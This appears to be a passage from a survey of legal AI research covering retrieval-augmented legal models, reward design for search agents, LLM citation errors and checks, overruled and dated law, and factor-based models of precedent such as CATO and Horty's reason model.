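| Legal-R1 with plain retrieval | 59.55 |
| Full Legal-R1 after imitation only | 59.98 |
| Full Legal-R1 | 60.28 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion weights), no retrieval | 66.47 |

With a good search system, an 8-billion-weight model appears to get most of the way to the performance of a model 35 times its size. Most of its improvement came from plain retrieval, which raised its score from 27.85 to 55.91. Everything specific to Legal-R1 added another 4.37 points, including 0.30 from reinforcement learning and 0.73 from the new reranking. Reranking lowered the untrained model's score by 1.24 points.

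It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from retrieval. On LawBench, the untrained model with plain retrieval averaged 0.35 search rounds per question, so it searched on at most 35% of the questions. Yet its score on the usual measures more than doubled, from 24.70 to 52.02. Part of the gain may come from the separate Judge agent, which tidies the final answer. On LexEval, the trained model without retrieval scored 55.51 on the usual measures, almost as much as the full system's 56.54. Most of the improvement there seems to come from training, perhaps partly because it taught the model the expected form of answer.

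In *LegalEvolver*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave the same 8-billion-weight model search tools for predicting criminal judgments, and its overall score rose only from 43.7 to 45.2. The tasks differ, but this result also suggests that a 28-point gain from retrieval is not typical.

The comparison with DeepSeek's larger model also can't separate the effect of architecture from that of size, because the researchers never gave that model the search system. The larger model also assigned half of the scores, including its own, although it led by about five points on the usual measures too. On LawBench, Legal-R1 processed about 10,900 tokens per question, twice as many as the untrained model with plain retrieval.

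*GLARE* shows the effect of model size more clearly. With precedents pasted into its prompt, a model with 32 billion weights named the right charge in 88.5% of cases. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, scored 84.8% without them. A 72-billion-weight model with the same precedents scored 88.1%, so more than doubling the size brought no gain once the cases were available. BERT, which is much smaller but was trained on this task, scored 85.8%.

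In *LRAS*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained models of three sizes to search. Average scores rose with size, from 59.6 with 4 billion weights to 65.1 with 8 billion and 67.5 with 14 billion. The smallest model after training did slightly better than the largest before training (58.9). Relevant cases and training can therefore make up for a large difference in size on a narrow task, but size still matters. GLARE and Legal-R1 each tested their largest model only without retrieval, so neither shows how much search would add to the strongest models.

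Legal-R1 also does not show whether precedents help, because Pang and colleagues never removed them while keeping statutes. They tested statute search, where the system found the right provision for 81% of queries and BM25 found it for 78%, but they reported no such test for precedents. Their clearest example of retrieval helping also concerns a statute. When asked for an article of the consumer protection law, the trained model without retrieval produced an old version that lacked a clause on personal data, while the full system gave the current text. The evidence that precedents help comes from GLARE and PLJP, where removing them lowered charge accuracy by about ten points.

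### Rewarding the answer or the search

Zhou and colleagues trained models, called LRAS, that can search the open web. Another model summarises the five best pages for each query. The reward depends on the answer and its format, not on the search. A correct answer in the right format scores 1, and a format error lowers the score by a small amount. A wrong answer in the right format scores only that small amount.

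Untrained models often fail to look things up. Of 705 questions that a model had answered wrongly, it used the search tool on only 202, and the search corrected 58 of those answers. To address this, the researchers first trained the models on 2,675 examples of when to search, then applied reinforcement learning to questions that the models still got wrong at least half the time.

The models learned to search more although the reward had no term for searching. After imitation, they searched more than once in fewer than 3% of questions, but after reinforcement learning, the smallest model did so in 49.7%. The largest model answered 58.5% of the questions where it searched repeatedly correctly, compared with 35.9% after imitation alone. On difficult questions, repeated searches are more likely to lead to a right answer, so rewarding right answers also rewards the searches that produced them.

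This kind of reward is the same whether the model searched well or guessed correctly by luck. Some test questions also come from public legal exams, so a model searching the web might find the answer instead of the law. LRAS has no case store, so it can retrieve a precedent only if a web page discusses it.

LegalEvolver, published in November 2026, rewards each query as well as the result. It predicts the applicable articles, the charge and the prison term in criminal cases, using separate searches for statutes, precedents, judicial interpretations and sentencing guidelines. Yang and colleagues found that poor queries were the main cause of failed searches. For example, if a defendant borrows someone's phone and runs off with it, a search for the elements of fraud misses the key question of whether the victim meant to give up the phone permanently or only lend it. A better query combines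 a description of what happened with the question of how theft differs from fraud.

To reward good search queries, the researchers collected successful and failed attempts at the same case. A language model compared the queries and proposed criteria for good ones, such as including the amount of money when searching for cases about sentencing. The researchers kept the criteria that also favoured the better attempts when tested on a separate set of comparisons. The criteria depend on the search tool and on whether the model is working on the charge or the sentence.

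A language model then scores every query against the relevant criteria:

R = λ₁ · outcome + λ₂ · format + λ₃ · average query score

Suppose an attempt contains two searches. The first fully meets a criterion with a weight of 0.6 and earns one third of the marks on another with a weight of 0.4, so it scores 0.73. If the second search scores 0.40, the average query score is 0.57. An attempt without any searches gets zero for this part. The score measures how well the model wrote its query, so a query can earn full marks even when its results are useless.

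After each round of training, the researchers updated the criteria using the improved model's attempts. The full system scored 61.5 overall, modestly above the 59.9 it scored without any reward for queries and the 60.4 it scored with fixed criteria. Most of the improvement came from the initial training on successful examples, which alone raised the untrained model's score from 47.2 to 58.5. Accuracy on prison terms remained low, at 22% for cases with one defendant and 26% for cases with several.

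| System | Reward for the answer | Reward for the search | Reward for honest citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRAS | Correct answer | None | None |
| LegalEvolver | Correct articles, charge and prison term | Quality of each query | None |
| Legal-R1 | Match with the reference answer | Teacher's steps, useful evidence and quality of queries | None |

LegalEvolver comes closest to rewarding citations, since it gives credit for naming articles of the criminal code, but it only checks that they are the right articles. None of the systems is rewarded for naming the precedents that affected its answer, or penalized for naming one that did not. In Legal-R1, the Judge agent writes the final answer and is not trained, so rewarding such citations would also require training that agent.

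Researchers have trained models on other properties of legal sources. Zhou and colleagues mention earlier work on Thai law that rewarded citations, and *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) trains search agents to account for the dates of laws. Training on correct answers might also improve citation faithfulness, but accuracy scores cannot show whether it does.

### Precedents in Chinese criminal law

PLJP, GLARE, JUSTICE and LegalEvolver all use Chinese criminal cases, and Legal-R1's case store contains only Chinese criminal cases. In China, the criminal code defines the offences and precedent is only a secondary source, although Wu, Zhou and colleagues note that judges in civil law systems increasingly have to take precedent into account.

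A Chinese criminal case can show a model how courts usually apply a charge or how long sentences tend to be. The model doesn't have to extract a ratio from the case, because the rule is already in the code. That may be why the facts and results of five similar cases were nearly as useful as GLARE's full system.

Ana's case would be harder. The rule that makes the mechanic pay comes from the coat decision, so a search for statutes might find nothing, and a result without its reasons would not show how far the rule extends. Legal-R1's formula would also fit her case poorly. A civil claim has no prison sentence to compare, and a fixed score for each court cannot show that a court's decisions bind the courts below it but not those above. In Legal-R1, high relevance can also outweigh authority, but a common law judge can't set aside a binding precedent just because a lower court's decision has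 more similar facts.

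## Checking that a cited case exists, supports the point and still binds

When lawyers cite a case as binding, they vouch for four things: the case exists, it says what they claim, it is still good law, and it comes from a court that the judge must follow. Suppose Ana asks a language model to write her argument against the mechanic. The model could fail her in four ways:

- It cites a decision about a watchmaker that no court ever made.
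- It cites the real coat decision as proof that repairers must pay for flood damage, although the judge's only remark about floods suggested the opposite.
- It cites the coat decision although a higher court has since overruled it, or relies on a statute that took effect after the theft.
- It presents a foreign court's decision as one that Ana's judge has to follow.

The flood example fails on citation correctness because the cited case does not support the statement attached to it. A citation can pass all these checks without having influenced the model's answer. Whether it did influence the answer is a question of citation faithfulness.

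### Invented cases

In 2023 a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* because their brief cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl et al., 2024) studied what language models invent about the law. In one task, a model received a case's citation and year and had to state the main holding. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) checked 300 of those answers against legal databases and could confirm only 42.

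Retrieval reduces invented material but does not eliminate it. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (de Martim, 2026) reports that when Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested commercial legal research tools that use retrieval, a substantial share of the answers still contained invented material. De Martim argues that the typical error has changed, and that systems with retrieval tend to cite real documents that are incomplete, out of date or without authority on the point.

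Liu and colleagues also tested whether newer models invent fewer cases. They gave eight ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. A citation counted as invented if no such case existed, or if the name belonged to one case and the volume and page number to another. The rate fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. If errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one invented case at GPT-4o's rate and a 74% chance at GPT-5.1's. GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, so current models may differ.

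A program can catch most invented cases by looking them up in a complete database. *Falkor-IRAC* (2026) checks citations against a graph of Indian judgments. In a small test, it accepted all eight real cases and rejected both invented ones. But the graph held only 51 judgments, so the system would also have rejected almost all other real Indian cases. Liu and colleagues had the same problem with CourtListener, a free collection of American decisions, which lacked 132 of the correct citations in their test. Gemini 2.5 Flash reported 65.9% of these correct citations as errors. GPT-5 looked elsewhere more often and reported 25.0%.

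Liu and colleagues counted more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations. They list *Lexos Media v. Overstock*, a Kansas ruling of February 2026, among those in which lawyers blamed a lack of time for not checking. In a Delaware case reported in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a federal magistrate judge found that three attorneys had broken professional rules by filing a brief with invented authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two and spared the local lawyer, who had received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility.

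Opposing lawyers may also have to check citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court refused to award sanctions to the opposing lawyers because they had not alerted the court to the other side's invented citations.

### Real cases that do not support the claim

Confirming that a case exists does not show whether a quotation attributed to it is real. In a March 2025 filing in *Harris v. Take-Two*, a Colorado lawsuit, the plaintiff attributed a quotation about courts' power to punish bad-faith conduct to a Supreme Court decision that does not contain it. Verma (2026) gives a similar example in *Is this Citation on Point?*, from a filing that correctly cited *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*. The quoted sentence matched a principle discussed in that litigation but did not appear in the opinion.

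In *CanLegalRAGBench*, Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues (2026) measured how often answers go beyond their sources. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write 532 questions based on Canadian judgments. Three models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, then answered the questions using retrieved cases. A grading model split each answer into single claims and checked them against the retrieved text. It found no support for between 23% and 29% of the claims. When the researchers supplied passages from the right cases instead of search results, the range was still 20% to 25%, so better retrieval alone would fix little of the problem.

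Some unsupported claims were still sound. The researchers examined 25 unsupported claims from the model that did best with search results and classed 40% as hallucinations. Most of the rest followed from the sources but used very different words. The researchers also examined 25 from the model that did best when given the right cases, and classed 58% as hallucinations. These included misapplied legal tests and confusion between "shall not" and "may not". Combining these shares with each model's overall rate of unsupported claims gives a rough estimate that 9% to 12% of all claims were wrong. The samples were small, and the study did not test the strongest models.

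Verma tested whether language models can detect such errors. The test used about 2,000 citations from American court opinions and 750 from legal briefs. Verma replaced some with citations to a different case. In others, Verma kept the case but changed the page number, so that the model received a page from the right judgment that usually discussed something else. The model read the paragraph containing the citation and the cited page, then decided whether the page supported the claim. These are four of the fourteen results for court opinions:

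| Model | Wrong cases caught | Wrong pages caught | Valid citations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 60.6% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% |

One citation correctly pointed to page 364 of a ruling about a Trump casino to support the point that courts must read statements in context. Verma changed the page to 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and attributed a sentence to page 371 that does not appear there. It invented similar content in its explanations for about two thirds of the wrong pages it failed to catch.

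A wrong page number is a less serious error than a wrong rule, since the case may support the claim on another page. But the result shows that models often accept a passage on the right topic without checking what it says.

Ordinary text search could catch many of these errors. Most of the wrong-page examples contained a quotation, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words did not appear on the cited page. Verma instead told the models to look for the quoted words and for specific support. This raised GPT-5.4's detection of wrong pages from 59.8% to 73.2%, but also raised its false-alarm rate from 13.1% to 19.5%. Even without these instructions, if 5 of 100 citations had the wrong page, the model would catch about three of the errors and wrongly flag about twelve correct citations.

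Liu and colleagues gave models search tools and asked them to find errors inserted into excerpts from older briefs. GPT-5 found 95% of slightly altered quotations, 83% of misdescribed rulings and 53% of wrong page numbers. Wrong page numbers were harder for GPT-5 to find than misdescribed rulings, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers, although the researchers call misdescribed rulings the hardest errors to detect.

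Overall, GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of its warnings were right. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, found 63%, and 76% of its warnings were right. Half of the brief excerpts contained an inserted error, so a larger share of the warnings would be false in real briefs with fewer errors.

### Overruled precedents

Lawyers check whether a case is still good law with a citator, a service that lists later decisions citing the case and labels how each one treated it. LexisNexis, Westlaw and Bloomberg Law employ editors for this work, but *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) cites comparisons in which these services missed or mislabelled many negative treatments. CourtListener has no such labels. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a search tool for lawyers who represent people unable to afford one. The tool left out general case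 law because its developers could not tell which cases were still valid.

*Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested whether language models can recognise an overruling. It used 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later decision explicitly overruled the earlier one. Each model read the full later opinion and answered three questions: which cases did the opinion overrule, did it overrule the earlier case in the pair, and did the earlier case overrule the later one?

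| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the reversed claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |

The dates alone answer the reversed question, so the perfect scores are weak evidence of legal understanding. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42% mostly because it answered "unknown" 131 times. GPT-5 answered "unknown" only three times but wrongly answered "no" for 55 overrulings. Its accuracy at naming the overruled cases was also lower for older decisions, falling from 82% for those since 1954 to 35% for those before 1882, although there were only 17 in the oldest group.

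Half of the opinions were longer than 17,600 words, which makes this test harder than the one in *LegalBench* (2023), where a model reads a short excerpt and decides whether it overrules an earlier decision. The test is still easier than legal research in one respect, because the models received the overruling decision, whereas Ana's lawyer would start with the coat decision and have to find any later case that overruled it. The study also left out cases in which a court overruled a decision without using the word, as the Strasbourg court did in 1990.

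Demir and Canbaz tested a wider range of treatments on 239 pairs of American cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the correct label from five broad options 79.1% of the time. Always answering "limited or distinguished" would have scored 65%, because most of the pairs fit that label. The model recognised 70% of the treatments that invalidated a precedent. The paper is inconsistent about whether the model received only the relevant paragraphs or the whole later opinion. The data came from cases that commercial services had already marked as negative, so the test does not measure how often models would wrongly flag ordinary citations.

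### Why similarity search misses later changes

If a higher court overrules the coat decision, the decision's text stays the same, and so do its embedding and its similarity to Ana's case. The retriever therefore ranks it as highly as before. De Martim argues more generally that legal validity depends on official acts and their dates, which similarity of meaning cannot represent.

Cosine similarity also cannot show which of two courts binds the other. It is the same in both directions, whereas a higher court binds a lower one and not the reverse. De Martim makes this point about clauses and the articles that contain them, but it applies equally to courts.

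Brazil's rulings on the presumption of innocence show why the date of a cited case matters. The constitutional clause has had the same wording since 1988. In 1991 the Federal Supreme Court allowed imprisonment after a conviction in a second court, even if further appeals were possible. In 2009 it required a final judgment before imprisonment. It reversed itself in 2016 and restored the 2009 position in 2019. These rulings all concern the same clause and question, so a similarity search could easily rank an outdated one first.

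De Martim proposes storing each legal event with the rule as it stood before and after. To find the rule for a given date, a program starts with the original law and applies every recorded event up to that date. For 2017, for example, this would give the rule set by a 2016 decision. De Martim reports no experiments, and the proposal mainly concerns legislation.

Similarity is not enough by itself, but a system can combine it with other information. For example, it can remove documents that were not in force and rank the rest by similarity. Citation graphs can also help, as long as each link records what the later court did. A link to the coat decision could mean that a court followed, distinguished or overruled it, and labelling those links automatically would be subject to the error rates that Demir and Canbaz found. PILOT's penalty for older cases and Legal-R1's bonus for higher courts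 change the ranking, but neither can exclude an overruled case.

### Matching the law to the date of the dispute

Language models often apply current law to old events. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, tested nine models on samples from about 52,000 Chinese civil judgments. China's new Civil Code took effect in 2021, but courts still apply earlier statutes to many older disputes. The researchers scored how closely each model's chosen provisions and versions matched those the court had cited. Every model scored above 0.70 when the new law applied and below 0.25 when the old law did.

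Lack of knowledge was probably not the main cause. When the researchers showed the models a provision and asked whether it came from the new code or an earlier statute, accuracy was at least 88%. A hint about the timing of laws raised GPT-5.4's score on the older disputes from 0.237 to 0.416, which is still poor.

*Can LLMs Time Travel?* trained a 7-billion-parameter search agent to take dates into account. The agent searches a database of every version of 16 major Chinese statutes, which records when each article was in force. A program extracts the date from the agent's query and keeps only the versions in force at that time. In an inheritance dispute from 2001 to 2004, this filter returned the old Inheritance Law, under which a recorded will could not override a notarised one. Agents without the filter used the 2021 code and reached the opposite result.

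The agent learned to write dated searches even though its training rewarded correct answers and did not directly reward such searches. On the seven main tasks it wrote 502 queries that mentioned a date, while the other search agents wrote at most 227. Its average score was 55.9, compared with 39.2 for the best competing agent built on the same model and 50.6 for DeepSeek-V3.2 without search. The lead over DeepSeek comes almost entirely from one task, reciting an article as it stood in a given year, where the agent scored 96.7 and DeepSeek 63.3. On the other six tasks, the agent averaged 49.1 and DeepSeek 48.4. The date filter therefore helps greatly in retrieving the right text, but its benefit for other legal questions is less clear.

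The store contains no case law, and precedents need a different rule from statutes. A new statute normally governs only later events, but a decision that overrules a precedent normally applies to past events too. If a higher court overruled the coat decision after the theft but before Ana's judgment, her judge would normally have to apply the new ruling. A filter for precedents should therefore usually use the date of the judgment rather than the date of the events, which a filter for statutes uses.

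Whether evidence applies can also depend on its date. *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (2025) gives the example of a doctor accused of negligence, whose conduct a court must assess using the medical knowledge available when the doctor acted.

Validity dates are also harder to assign to cases than to statutes. A later court may overrule a decision on one issue and leave the rest intact, so each ruling on a point of law should have its own dates.

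### Checking the court

A program can usually identify the deciding court from the citation and check it against a table of which courts bind which. Tests of legal AI often omit this simple step. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation largely ignored dates and the rank of courts, and Verma did not score whether an authority was binding or only persuasive.

Whether a decision binds can depend on dates and overruling as well as the rank of the court. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) sets out formal rules that combine all three. Suppose the court in the coat case ignored an earlier binding decision that repairers never pay for theft. Lawyers call such a ruling per incuriam, meaning "through lack of care", and under these rules it does not bind Ana's judge. But if a court with the power to do so had overruled the earlier decision before the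 coat case, the coat decision does bind. A model can therefore get the answer wrong if its database lacks either the earlier decision or the one that overruled it.

### How an automated check could work

A checking program could take each citation through five steps, starting with the existence of the case because the later steps depend on it:

| Step | Method | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the case exists | Look up the citation and compare the name, court and year | High with a complete database |
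| Locate the passage | Search for the quoted words, or rank paragraphs if there is no quotation | High for exact quotations, lower for paraphrases |
| Test support | Have a language model compare the passage with the claim | Useful for a first screening |
| Trace later treatment | Collect later decisions that cite the case and classify what each did | Good for collecting them, too low for the final classification |
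| Check the court | Compare the deciding court with a table of binding courts | High for rank alone |

The program would first match the coat decision's name to its citation. If the database had no record, the program should report "not found" instead of "invented" and try another source. It would then find the passage about unsecured property and use a language model to check whether it supports the exact sentence in Ana's brief. Finally, it would list every later decision that cites the case, with possible overrulings first, and mark whether the court's decisions bind Ana's judge.

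Fixed steps like these would also avoid some of the waste that Liu and colleagues observed when models chose their own searches. GPT-5 repeated a citation lookup in 39.7% of excerpts, and it ran out of steps in 36.7% of the misses the researchers examined. Wasted searches would add up quickly in a long brief, and the longest one they collected had more than 1,000 citations.

A lawyer would still have to read the passage and any decision that might have overruled the case. This can take longer than the original research. Experts in Zhao and colleagues' study needed more than an hour per question to judge the cases returned by several systems, but only about 15 to 23 minutes to write each reference answer. The lawyer would also have to decide whether the passage is part of the ratio. The judge's remark about floods comes from the right court and a valid decision, but Ana's judge does not have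 to follow it because it is not part of the ratio.

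## Following or distinguishing a retrieved case

Suppose a search finds the coat decision, and a lawyer confirms that it is still good law and binds Ana's judge. The judge must then decide whether the reason for that decision applies to Ana's facts, or whether a difference such as a signed note justifies distinguishing it. Predictors that average the outcomes of similar cases do not include this step. The models that Valvoda and Cotterell studied showed almost no sign of using precedents that judges had distinguished.

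Researchers in AI and law have worked on this step for more than thirty years, mostly with cases about trade secrets. A trade secret is valuable business information, such as a formula, that its owner keeps from competitors. The owner can sue someone who obtains it by improper means.

### Turning facts into factors

HYPO, a system developed by Kevin Ashley, compared trade-secret cases along dimensions. A dimension is an aspect of the facts that can favour one side more or less strongly. For example, telling ten outsiders about a formula hurts its owner more than telling one. Vincent Aleven's CATO, which taught students to argue from cases, used simpler units called factors. A factor is a recurring type of fact that favours one side, and in CATO it is either present or absent. The full list has 26 factors, including these:

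| Factor | Side it favours |
|---|---|
| The defendant obtained the information by deception | Plaintiff |
| The plaintiff took security measures | Plaintiff |
| The defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement | Plaintiff |
| The plaintiff disclosed the information to outsiders | Defendant |
| Competitors could learn the information by taking the product apart (reverse engineering) | Defendant |
| The plaintiff took no security measures | Defendant |

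*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2025) restates CATO's rule for which differences between cases matter. A difference is a distinction if it makes the new case weaker for the side that won the precedent. This happens when the new case lacks a factor that helped the winner or has an extra factor that helps the loser.

In one example, a company without security measures lost its case. A second company also had none and had waived confidentiality, but the former employee it sued knew the information was confidential. The employee's knowledge distinguishes the second case from the first because it favors the company, the side that lost before. The waiver doesn't distinguish the cases, since it only gives the court another reason to rule against the company.

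### When a precedent decides the new case

The philosopher John Horty used factors to define exactly when a precedent leaves a later court no choice. Horty (2011), in *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent*, wanted to explain how earlier decisions can constrain later courts and still leave them some freedom. Two of his models, the result model and the reason model, give different answers in this invented example:

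| Case | For the plaintiff | For the defendant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glue (precedent) | Deception, security measures | Disclosure | Plaintiff won because of deception |
| Paint | Deception | Disclosure | Undecided |
| Varnish | Deception | Disclosure, reverse engineering possible | Undecided |

In the glue case, a company kept its formula in a safe but had shown it to a few outsiders. A competitor then obtained it by trickery. The paint case is similar, except that the court heard no evidence about the company's security.

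Under the result model, a court must repeat the earlier result only if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024), in *When Precedents Clash*, write the test as two conditions, which in words are:

winner's factors in the precedent ⊆ same side's factors in the new case

other side's factors in the new case ⊆ other side's factors in the precedent

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. The paint case meets the second condition, since disclosure is the defendant's only factor in both cases. It fails the first, because the glue company had security measures and the paint company has none on record. The plaintiff's side is weaker than in the glue case, so the court may decide either way.

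The reason model also takes account of why the plaintiff won. Horty and Bench-Capon (2012), in *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*, start from the idea that a decision must be consistent with how earlier courts weighed the reasons on each side. The glue court had disclosure in front of it and still decided for the plaintiff because of deception. Its decision therefore ranks one above the other:

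{disclosure} < {deception}

The court's reason, or any larger set of the winner's factors that includes it, outranks any combination of the loser's factors present in the case. A later court may not reverse these rankings.

The court in the paint case must decide for the plaintiff, because the defendant could win only if disclosure outweighed deception, which would reverse the glue court's ranking. The missing security measures make no difference because the glue court did not rely on them. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) treats the result model as the special case of the reason model in which the reason for a decision includes every factor that favoured the winner.

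The varnish case adds a factor for the defendant, because a competitor could have worked out the formula by analysing the product. The glue court never weighed deception against this factor, so the new court has a choice:

- It can follow the glue case and decide for the plaintiff because of deception. This adds the ranking {disclosure, reverse engineering} < {deception}, and later courts can no longer distinguish the glue case on this ground.
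- It can distinguish the glue case and decide for the defendant because reverse engineering was possible. This adds {deception} < {reverse engineering}, which also binds later courts.
- It can distinguish more cautiously, by relying on reverse engineering and disclosure together. The new ranking then covers only cases in which the defendant has both factors.

The court is free to decide for the defendant, but it may not give disclosure alone as its reason, because that would contradict the glue decision.

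Lawyers more often describe distinguishing as adding an exception to an earlier rule. The rule from the glue case, "a plaintiff wins if the defendant used deception", gains the exception "unless reverse engineering was possible". The glue case would still have the same result under the modified rule, as the traditional limits on distinguishing require. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty proves that this account allows the same decisions as the reason model.

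### Precedents that conflict

Horty's models assume that past decisions are consistent with each other, but real courts sometimes contradict earlier decisions. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* gives an example with the same four factors:

| Case | For the plaintiff | For the defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Security measures | Disclosure, reverse engineering | Plaintiff |
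| 2 | Security measures, deception | Reverse engineering | Defendant |
| 3 | Security measures, deception | Disclosure, reverse engineering | Undecided |

The plaintiff won case 1 but lost case 2 on stronger facts. Under the result model, case 1 now requires a decision for the plaintiff in case 3, and case 2 requires one for the defendant. The facts alone do not determine which case to follow, so Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo also use each decision's date and court. They discard decisions that do not bind the present court, then those that a later court has overruled or that the same court made in disregard of a binding precedent. If the remaining decisions conflict, the present court follows the most recent one from the highest court.

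Their longer example uses the courts of England and Wales. The High Court must decide a new case, and six earlier decisions are relevant to it. From oldest to newest, they are:

| Decision | Court | Winner | Effect on the new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supreme Court | Plaintiff | None, because decision 3 overruled it |
| 2 | A court below the Supreme Court | Plaintiff | Binding, but decision 3 outranks it |
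| 3 | Supreme Court | Defendant | Determines the result |
| 4 | High Court | Plaintiff | None, because it ignored decision 3 |
| 5 | County court | Defendant | None, because county courts do not bind the High Court |
| 6 | County court | Plaintiff | None, for the same reason |

The defendant wins, although the plaintiff won four of the six earlier cases. A predictor that averaged these outcomes would rate the plaintiff more likely to win. So would one that gave more weight to recent decisions, because the plaintiff won two of the last three.

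Formal models differ in how they treat a past decision that violated a higher court's precedent. In G. L. Broughton's 2019 model, a single such decision means that no precedent can force the result of a new case. Di Florio and colleagues discard the decision if the present court is free to ignore it. Their method can still leave a conflict when the highest court issues two opposing decisions at about the same time, and it then allows both results. Someone must also tell the method which earlier cases are relevant, and Di Florio and colleagues report no experiments with real judgments.

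### Testing language models on distinctions

The reason model determines which decisions a court may reach, but not how lawyers should argue about the differences between two cases, which was CATO's purpose. CATO groups factors under broader concerns. For example, it groups security measures with a nondisclosure agreement because both show that a company took reasonable steps to protect its property.

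Suppose the competitor in the paint case had signed such an agreement. The competitor's lawyer could point out that the glue company had security measures and the paint company has none on record. The paint company's lawyer could downplay this distinction, because the agreement served the same purpose. Without the agreement or a similar factor, the competitor's lawyer could emphasise the distinction. Zhang and colleagues call a distinction significant if one side can emphasise it and the other cannot downplay it. A significant distinction is not always enough to win, since the reason model would still require a decision for the paint company.

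Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models can apply these rules. They generated pairs of cases with four factors each and gave the models the factors directly, so the models did not have to find them in a judgment. For the two harder tasks, the models also received CATO's full hierarchy of concerns. A conventional program worked out the correct answers. There were 253 problems for each task:

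| Model | Find all distinctions | Assess one distinction | Find all significant distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92.1% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 85.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning | 100% | 78.7% | 34.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 77.1% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 64.8% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-235B without reasoning | 100% | 30.0% | 0% |

In one problem, unlike in the precedent, the defendant's product was identical to the plaintiff's. gpt-oss-120b classified this distinction as significant, but it did not account for the invasive techniques that the defendant in the precedent had used to get the information, which supported the plaintiff on the same legal issue.

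Scores in the last column are low partly because one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. With four distinctions, a model that gets each one right 79% of the time would get all four right about 38% of the time, which is close to Qwen's 34%. For GPT-5, the same calculation gives 72%, far above its score of 23%. Even with eight distinctions, the most these pairs allow, it gives about 52%. GPT-5 therefore seems to have had trouble keeping track of the whole problem, unless the distinctions in the last task were harder.

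The middle column is also uncertain. The paper describes that task as two yes-or-no answers, but its printed instructions call for only one, on whether the distinction is significant. If the models gave a single answer, random guessing would score 50%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 65% would be much less impressive.

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that models reasoned for longer on problems they got wrong. In the middle task, GPT-5 averaged 4,456 reasoning tokens for wrong answers and 3,081 for right ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, used slightly fewer tokens when it was wrong. Hard problems probably take longer and produce more errors, so the figures do not show that longer reasoning is harmful. Qwen's scores suggest that reasoning helps a great deal.

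All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better. But a short program solves these problems perfectly once it has the factors and the hierarchy. A practical system could use such a program for the comparison and a language model to find the factors in a written judgment, a step the test leaves out.

### From written facts to factors

Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, built a system of this kind and tested it on invented credit card applications instead of court cases. The new application is a list of factors, such as insufficient income or a long employment history, and each past case is a short description in ordinary language. For each past case, a language model decides whether the new application's factors cover everything relevant in the description. If they do, the model lists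 the factors the two cases share.

A program then works out the result from a default answer, such as rejection. A relevant past case with the opposite outcome can defeat the default, and a more specific past case can defeat that one in turn. Suppose the bank once rejected an applicant with a limited credit history. It later approved one who had a limited history and a low income but a stable job. A new applicant has a limited history and a good relationship with the bank. The approval is irrelevant because the new applicant lacks two of its factors, the low income and the stable job, so the program rejects the application.

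The researchers compared this system with giving a language model all the cases at once. The table shows how often GPT-4o reached the answer that the program would have given with perfect factors, when the default was rejection:

| Factors in the new application (out of 10) | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 54% | 56% | 46% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-4o alone, with the method explained | 64% | 66% | 52% | 22% | 28% |
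| GPT-4o with the program | 24% | 42% | 74% | 84% | 98% |
| Approximate share of past cases that are relevant | 6% | 13% | 25% | 50% | 100% |

Fungwacharakorn and colleagues conclude that formal reasoning becomes more important as the number of factors grows. GPT-4o alone did sometimes just count the factors on each side, even after being told to ignore which side a factor favoured. But the last row suggests another explanation for the program's improvement. The language model tended to call irrelevant past cases relevant. This let in many irrelevant cases with six factors, but with all ten, every past case is relevant, so "yes" is always correct. Legal searches are more like the left side of the table, since most retrieved cases have facts that the present one lacks.

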